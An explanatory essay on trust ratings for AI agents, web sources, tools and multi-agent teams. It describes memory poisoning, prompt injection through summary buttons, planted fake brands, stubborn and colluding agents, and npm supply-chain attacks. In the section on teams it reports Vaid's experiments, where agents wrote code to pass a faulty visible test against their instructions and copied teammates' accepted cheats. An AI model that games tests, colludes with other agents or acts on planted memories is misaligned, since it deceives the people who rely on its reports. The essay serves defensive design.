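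Accuracy is the only criterion that a site can't meet without publishing true claims. A propaganda site that publishes true claims to earn a high rating helps readers, at least until it uses that rating to spread the lie it had planned.

### One lie after 98 true claims

Suppose a site has 98 correct claims out of 100, so it scores 99/102, or 0.971. A week before the election it publishes a false ballot deadline, and reviewers catch it. The score falls to 99/103, or 0.961. The site could tell eight such lies in a row and still score 0.90.

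The formula treats every claim as equally likely to be false, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. But an attacker will choose to falsify the claim that matters most. The table compares the ordinary score with three ways of penalizing the lie more heavily. It assumes that the site's last 20 claims before the lie were true, and that five of the 100 were about something important and were true.

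| Method | Score before the lie | Score after | True claims needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all checks equally | 0.971 | 0.961 | 33 |
| Count only the last 20 checks | 0.955 | 0.909 | 20 |
| Rate important claims separately | 0.857 | 0.750 | 6 important ones |
| Count an important lie as 20 errors | 0.971 | 0.811 | 660 |

Faster forgetting makes the site's score fall further but also recover sooner. An attacker who can copy true claims from official notices could produce another 20 very quickly.

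Separate ratings for minor and important claims are better, because a site can't earn trust on important claims by being accurate about minor ones. A dishonest site has to build its record on the kind of claim it wants to lie about. But important claims are rare, so honest sites would also have low ratings on them for a long time.

Counting the lie as 20 errors makes recovery very slow, but an honest mistake about a deadline would lower Marlow Votes' rating just as much. The rating would also no longer estimate how often the site is right, so an agent couldn't safely use it in a weighted vote.

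None of these methods affects the first lie. An attacker who needs to mislead voters only once doesn't care about its score afterwards. The remaining option is to limit what any rating permits, so that even a site rated 0.99 isn't enough to settle an important question alone. For a ballot deadline, the agent would need the county's notice or a second independent source. In Kwon's tests, agents on all three models stopped making wrong decisions when they could check the false entry against an official directory. A second website would be less reliable than that directory, which was always right.

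Capping how much an agent can risk on one source can also make the attack unprofitable. If a good record costs $200 to build and an agent can't risk more than $50 on any source, whatever its rating, deceiving a single agent loses money. Deceiving 1,000 agents that share the same ratings file could still bring in $50,000, so widely shared ratings need tighter caps. Caps make ratings less useful for claims that the agent can't check any other way, which is where ratings would help most. That tradeoff seems justified for deadlines, doses and payments, but not for restaurant tips.

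### Should the criteria be secret?

Keeping the rating criteria secret would make it harder for sources to fake meeting them, and there is some evidence that knowing a defence helps attackers. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a prompt that warned models against saving memories from outside documents, then let the attack adapt to that warning. The attack's success rate rose from 6% to 65% against Kimi-K2.6 and from 1% to 15% against GPT-5.5, but stayed at zero against Claude and Gemini. When the defence also marked outside text as untrusted, adapting raised the success rate by about ten percentage points at most.

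Other defences hold even when the attacker knows them. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), the attacker fully knew the rule for which memories may lead to actions, and forged convincing confirmations in its text. None of its attacks succeeded, because the software checked where each memory came from and ignored any claims the text made about the memory.

Keeping the rating criteria secret probably wouldn't work for long, because a propagandist can publish slightly different pages and see which ones agents cite. An honest publisher has less reason to run such experiments, and an auditor who can't see the criteria can't tell whether the rater applied them fairly. Public criteria therefore help auditors more than attackers, as long as the criteria stay hard to satisfy once everyone knows them. Accuracy in a random sample of a publisher's own reporting mostly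 meets this condition, but having a corrections page doesn't.

Reviewers should keep secret which claims they will check next. They could put the list in a sealed file, publish the file's hash (the short code used in tamper-evident logs), and reveal the list after the checks. An auditor could then confirm that they hadn't swapped an awkward claim for an easy one.

### Gaming trust that nobody wrote down

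Leaving trust implicit doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate it. Hutchison (2026), in *Reading List*, summarises an experiment in which someone published invented statistics, which AI systems fetched and which later appeared as citations. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot dog eater. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) planted fake brands on web pages that models used for recommendations. Of the 1,154 answers that included a fake brand, 99% listed it as a recommended product, and a search for warning words found them in fewer than 1%.

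Implicit trust may also reward imitation more than explicit ratings would. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave models sets of ten products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. An attacker who can pass for such a brand gains that advantage, and no reviewer can reduce it by editing a record.

Written ratings create new weaknesses. An attacker can target a single entry and, if the ratings are public, check the score to see whether the attack worked. But a person can at least find and delete a planted entry.

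### Who may write to the record

In the invented record for Marlow Votes, two named reviewers can change the rating, while the agent can only propose changes. This would have stopped the entries Microsoft found, as long as the reviewers read the proposals properly. Software can add protection, but no safeguard prevents all manipulation.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
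| Screen the text of new entries | Many hidden orders | Plain false statements |
| Fix each entry's trust level by its origin | Outside text that passes itself off as the agent's own notes | A trusted tool that an attacker controls; requests that a link typed for the user |
| Let nobody raise their own trust level | Sites that promote themselves | Rivals who lower someone else's |
| Require two independent confirmations | One dishonest reviewer, or many copies of one claim | Two reviewers who rely on the same mistaken source |
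| Keep a tamper-evident log | Secret changes to old entries | Entries that were false from the start |

Screening is the weakest of these. In *Utility Under Attack*, a four-stage filter caught 83% of injected instructions in outside content but none of 360 plainly worded false memories. Those memories made up 1.2% of the store and cut answer accuracy from 85% to 30%. No filter can recognise a false statement from its wording alone, because a claim such as "Marlow Votes is reliable" reads the same whether or not it is true.

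Fixing trust by origin works much better. When an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary can look like part of the user's history. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks using such summaries succeeded up to 93% of the time. Defences that examined the text either missed the attacks or blocked legitimate actions as well, while a check on the recorded origin allowed no unauthorised actions. Louck's system likewise gives a summary the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. (The computer-checked proof about laundered claims, mentioned earlier, is also Louck's.)

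However, Louck assumes that the software labels each channel correctly and that attackers don't control the user's channel. A "Summarize with AI" button puts a company's words into the user's channel. To guard against this, an assistant would have to treat text from a link as outside content until the user has edited or confirmed it, and ask separately before saving anything about whom to trust.

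Louck's guarantee also covers only consequential actions, such as payments and changes to settings. An untrusted memory can still bias an answer, although the system shows where the memory came from. A planted rating does most of its harm by biasing answers, for example by changing which ballot deadline the agent believes. Ratings should therefore require two confirmations when someone changes the file, not only when the agent acts on it. This should apply to lower scores as well as higher ones, or a rival could lower a site's score with one false report. A reviewer who discovers a dangerous lie could suspend the site at once, but the suspension would end after a few days unless a second reviewer agreed.

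## Do ratings work for tools and other agents?

Reviewers can test a tool on any question they like, whereas with a website they can check only what it has already published. Suppose a developer wants to give the voter's agent a tool that takes an address in Marlow County and returns its voting district. The developer runs it on 300 addresses whose districts the county has confirmed, and it gets 297 right. That is 99%, with a 95% interval from 97% to 99.7%, and the check takes a few minutes of computer time. This avoids most of the difficulty of rating websites, because the developer chooses the sample and already has the right answers.

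The score describes only the version the developer tested. After each update, the developer could rerun 50 of the addresses and investigate the tool if it gets three or more wrong. An update that had fallen to 90% accuracy would fail this test 89% of the time, while one still at 99% would fail only 1.4% of the time. But the test counts only wrong answers, so it would miss an update that returned every district correctly and also sent a copy of each address to a stranger.

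A tool's record should name the exact version and include hashes of its code and its description, the short text an agent uses to decide when to call it. The maker writes this description and could change it after the tool is approved, for example from "finds voting districts" to "use this first for every question about elections". The tool would be as accurate as before, but the agent would call it far more often. If the tool runs on the maker's computers, the agent's developer never receives the code, and the maker can change it without announcing a new version. The developer can then only repeat the tests at unpredictable times.

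### Trusted packages, malicious versions

The best evidence on changed versions comes from npm, a registry where programmers share packages of code. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) reports in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that on March 31, 2026, an attacker took over the account of an axios maintainer and published two malicious versions of the package, which programs use to send web requests. The bad versions were on npm for no more than three hours, but Google put the package's downloads at over 100 million a week, and any sensible rating would have placed axios near the top that morning.

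Attacks on trusted packages seem to account for most of the danger. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that researchers at Databricks, a data company, examined about 5,400 malicious packages from the period December 2025 through October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had taken over made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded downloads. The download figures are monthly snapshots, so they measure how many users were at risk rather than how many installed a bad version. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August a single self-copying program got into more than 400 packages with over two billion monthly installs.

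Ratings of whole packages would probably have worked against the 93% that attackers created themselves, which had no track record and few users, but they would have failed against the 7% that mattered. Resetting a rating when the owner changes helps with websites, but it wouldn't have caught most of these attacks, because the attackers usually used a legitimate account and didn't change the ownership records.

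Comparing each version with the previous one is more promising. The Databricks researchers found new or changed installation scripts in 78% of the hijacked versions, compared with 4% of the packages that attackers had created. A developer would still need to know how often legitimate updates change those scripts before treating a change as a warning sign. Waiting until a version is at least a week old is even simpler. It would have kept an agent from installing the malicious axios release, but it would also delay security fixes by a week unless a reviewer approved them sooner.

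Skills that agents install can change in the same way. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) lists malicious skills on ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw skills, among the three main malware trends from January to mid-May. Agents don't reliably notice bad skills, since GPT-5.4-mini recommended a nonexistent skill in all ten SearchGEO tests.

### Faked download counts

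Programmers often check the download count of a package they don't know. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* (2026) describes how one group exploited this habit. JFrog, a software security company, spent six months tracking two dozen npm packages that posed as maths and finance libraries and showed more than 370 million downloads in total. Almost none came from real users. The group had set up throwaway GitHub projects that did nothing but reinstall the packages, day after day.

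One package from the same batch, indexed-btree, imitated the name of a genuine one, sorted-btree. Its malicious code ran only when another program used the package, not during installation, so a check for suspicious installation scripts would have missed it. The group made about a quarter of a million euros in cryptocurrency before the packages were removed from npm.

Download counts can be even easier to inflate. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes tests in which the security company published many versions of its own harmless packages. Automated systems, including scanners that check packages for malicious code, downloaded each new version. A package whose installation script changed with each version got about 158 downloads per version, so 64 versions would bring more than 10,000 downloads without any users.

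A developer can get a better count from its own log of its agents' calls to a tool and how each one turned out. The tool's maker can't inflate that log, but it will be short for any tool the agents have just started using.

### Who scores the members of a team?

An agent that works in a team also has to decide how much to trust the other members. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) propose that the system's owner should regularly test every agent on questions with known answers and use the results to set how much influence each agent has on the others.

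Their starting point is a model of how opinions spread among people. After each round of discussion, an agent's new opinion is

b_i(t+1) = γs_i + (1 − γ)[αb_i(t) + (1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

Here s_i is the agent's original opinion, b_i(t) is its current one, and w_ij is the trust it places in agent j. An agent with a high γ holds on to its original opinion, and one with a high α is slow to change its current one. The agents in the experiments argued in ordinary language and stated their beliefs after each round, without calculating any of this. The equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the model and the task.

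In the main tests, each team had six agents, one of which argued for a wrong answer over ten rounds. Half of the questions tested common sense, and the other half asked which software tool suited a request. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of a company that sets up its agent to steer a network shared by several providers, which it can do through persistence alone, without prompt injection.

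The attacker's position made a large difference. When all messages passed through the attacker, it turned 65% of initially correct answers into wrong ones. The figure was 33% when every agent could talk to every other, and 24% when the attacker was one of five agents around a central one.

The equation also shows where a trust rating helps. Let ψ be how far an honest agent ends up following the others, from 0 to 1, and let w be the trust that it gives an attacker who never changes its mind. If everyone talks to everyone, the attacker's share of the honest agents' final opinion is

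ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w))

If the attacker is at the centre, its share is simply ψ. The table gives the results for six agents when ψ is 0.5.

| Attacker's position | Same trust as the others (w = 0.20) | Low trust (w = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 17% | 2% |
| At the edge | 8% | 1% |

Giving an attacking agent a low trust rating removes nearly all of its influence unless it is at the centre of the network, where the other agents receive messages only from it. Developers should therefore use ordinary software to pass messages between agents, or at least give that job to the agent they have tested most.

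Abedini and colleagues report that adjusting trust protected the teams, even against attackers that adapted to the defence. But their attacker always argued for a wrong answer. An agent that answered the owner's test questions honestly and lied only about the Marlow County deadline would keep its full influence, like the website with 98 true claims and one lie.

When several members collude, the ratings depend on who does the scoring. Suppose six agents rate each other and three of them collude. The colluders give each other 1.0 and the honest agents 0. The honest agents, who have no evidence yet, give each other 0.9 and the colluders 0.5. Each colluder then averages 0.70 and each honest agent 0.36, so the colluders have almost twice the influence of the honest agents.

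If the owner scores the agents on questions with known answers, colluders can't raise each other's scores. When every agent talks to every other, three colluders would have a combined share of about 6% if each had a trust of 0.02, compared with 38% if each had 0.20. But the owner should test the agents separately, or the colluders could copy their answers from the most capable one among them.

### A good record earned alone

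Separate tests also have a serious weakness, because some agents behave very differently once they can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests it could see was faulty, so correct code would fail. Vaid instructed each agent not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

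When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model into teams that shared a file of everyone's code, and an automatic check labelled the code as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

A trust rating based on the solitary tests would be 93%, the share of the time this agent followed the rules. More solitary tests would narrow the interval around 93%, but in a team with one accepted cheat the agent followed the rules only 6% of the time. An agent's rating should therefore include the conditions under which it was tested, much as a journal's rating should include the subject it applies to.

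Besides teammates, an agent's instructions and underlying model also affect how often it cheats. A single agent cheated in 30 of 68 cases when its instructions included an extra sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In one experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the file raised gpt-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That doesn't justify a high rating for every Claude model, because Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

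Low ratings did not reliably stop agents from copying cheats. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents could still see from the rejected code that the method worked. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the code from the file would stop the spread. The same question arises for web pages, since an agent can still read a false claim on a page with a poor rating.

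Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When the file had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the file, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The influence also lasted into the next task. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. A developer who suspects that an agent has picked up bad habits from its team can therefore remove most of the effect by starting a new conversation. A good record from one conversation may also not apply to the next.

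Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% rate shouldn't be applied to other work. But in any registry that counts accepted work as success, an agent's record improves each time its cheating is accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

### Public registries

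Several projects would let agents carry ratings from one company to another. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries, has the most evidence of real use and has been running on Ethereum since January 2026. It has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback about them, and one for requests for independent checks of their work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the feedback registry's standard leaves scoring to outside services and warns them that averaging all the feedback would invite Sybil attacks. Xiong and colleagues, cited in *AgentValve* (2026), found that more than 98% of the feedback records on three blockchains contained neither proof of a payment nor a link to a task, and that adding one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90. Feedback without this evidence isn't necessarily fake, but nobody can tell the fake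 feedback from the real. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* argues that outside scoring services don't solve this, since they start from the same records.

Requiring proof of payment would help only a little, because someone who owns several agents can have one pay another. *AgentValve* proposes limiting a group of agents to the total trust that honest agents outside the group have extended to it. Adding fake members would not raise that total.

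HCS-25, a draft from an organisation called Hashgraph Online (HOL), combines many measurements into one score out of 100. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* lists 17 inputs, including uptime, test results, user feedback and downloads, each with a default weight. The score is their weighted average, and HOL says that anyone can recompute it. That is true of the sample record it gives, where arithmetic has a weight of 0.5 and the other components have a weight of 1:

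(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) / 4.5 = 87.4

The meaning of 87.4 is much less clear. The 99.7 is for uptime, and a tool that steals data can still have high uptime. The largest default weight, 6, goes to how often people prefer a model's answers to another model's. If the agent in the sample also scored 95 on that, its total would be 91.7. If the measured quality of its outputs then fell from 92.3 to 40, the total would still be 86.7, only 0.7 below the original 87.4. The inputs also include ERC-8004 feedback and download counts, and recomputing the average won't reveal whether someone faked them.

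Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, takes nearly the opposite approach. An agent would carry a score between 0 and 1, dated and signed by whoever issued it. Hood deliberately lets each issuer choose the formula, compares the arrangement to credit scoring, and invites companies such as Experian to take part. The signature would prove who issued a score of 0.8 and when, but a publisher or developer who disagreed with the score couldn't recalculate it. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not an approved standard. It expires on December 30, 2026, and its list of inputs is still a placeholder.

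The comparison with credit also depends on having plenty of data on outcomes. Lenders tell credit bureaus whether borrowers repaid, but very little of the feedback on ERC-8004 is tied to a task.

Hood's draft separates an agent's identity from its behaviour, which is worth keeping whether or not the scores are kept. An agent that merely claims to belong to a company gets a warning and, without a further certificate, can only look things up, even if its score is high. Agents in the top tier must prove their identity, for example by showing that they control a web domain. But proving identity doesn't limit an owner to one agent, so it wouldn't prevent a Sybil attack.

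### When a reputation adds information

For most tools, a developer can get better evidence than a reputation. A signature can show that a version came from the project's own release system, but not that the version is safe. On July 14, 2026, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the packages of AsyncAPI, a programming project. The attacker had slipped code into the project, and its normal release system then built and signed the malicious packages, so their signatures were valid. A developer can still use a hash to make sure that an agent runs exactly the version a reviewer approved.

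A sandbox, a closed environment for running code, protects the agent even when the reviewer was wrong. The tool for voting districts needs an address and a map. If it runs without access to the network or the voter's email, a malicious update can't send her address to anyone. Like the labels that limit what web pages can do, a sandbox works for tools that nobody has rated. It doesn't prevent wrong answers, so the developer also needs fresh tests. For an agent, those tests should include teammates' graded work.

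A reputation is most useful for what these checks can't cover. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 calls takes about 30,000 calls without a failure. That is a lot for one developer but very little for a popular tool's users combined. Only a long record can show how quickly a maker fixes faults or how often its updates break things. A reputation can also help a developer decide which five of 500 similar tools to test.

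Ratings matter more for agents whose work is expensive to check. If a company hires an outside agent to write a market report, verifying the whole report might cost as much as writing it. The agent's record on earlier reports may be the best evidence available, provided it includes the model version, whether the agent worked alone, and who verified each result. The company should still check a few claims in the new report. A tool with three years of good service deserves less suspicion than an unknown one, but its next version should still run without access to the voter's email.
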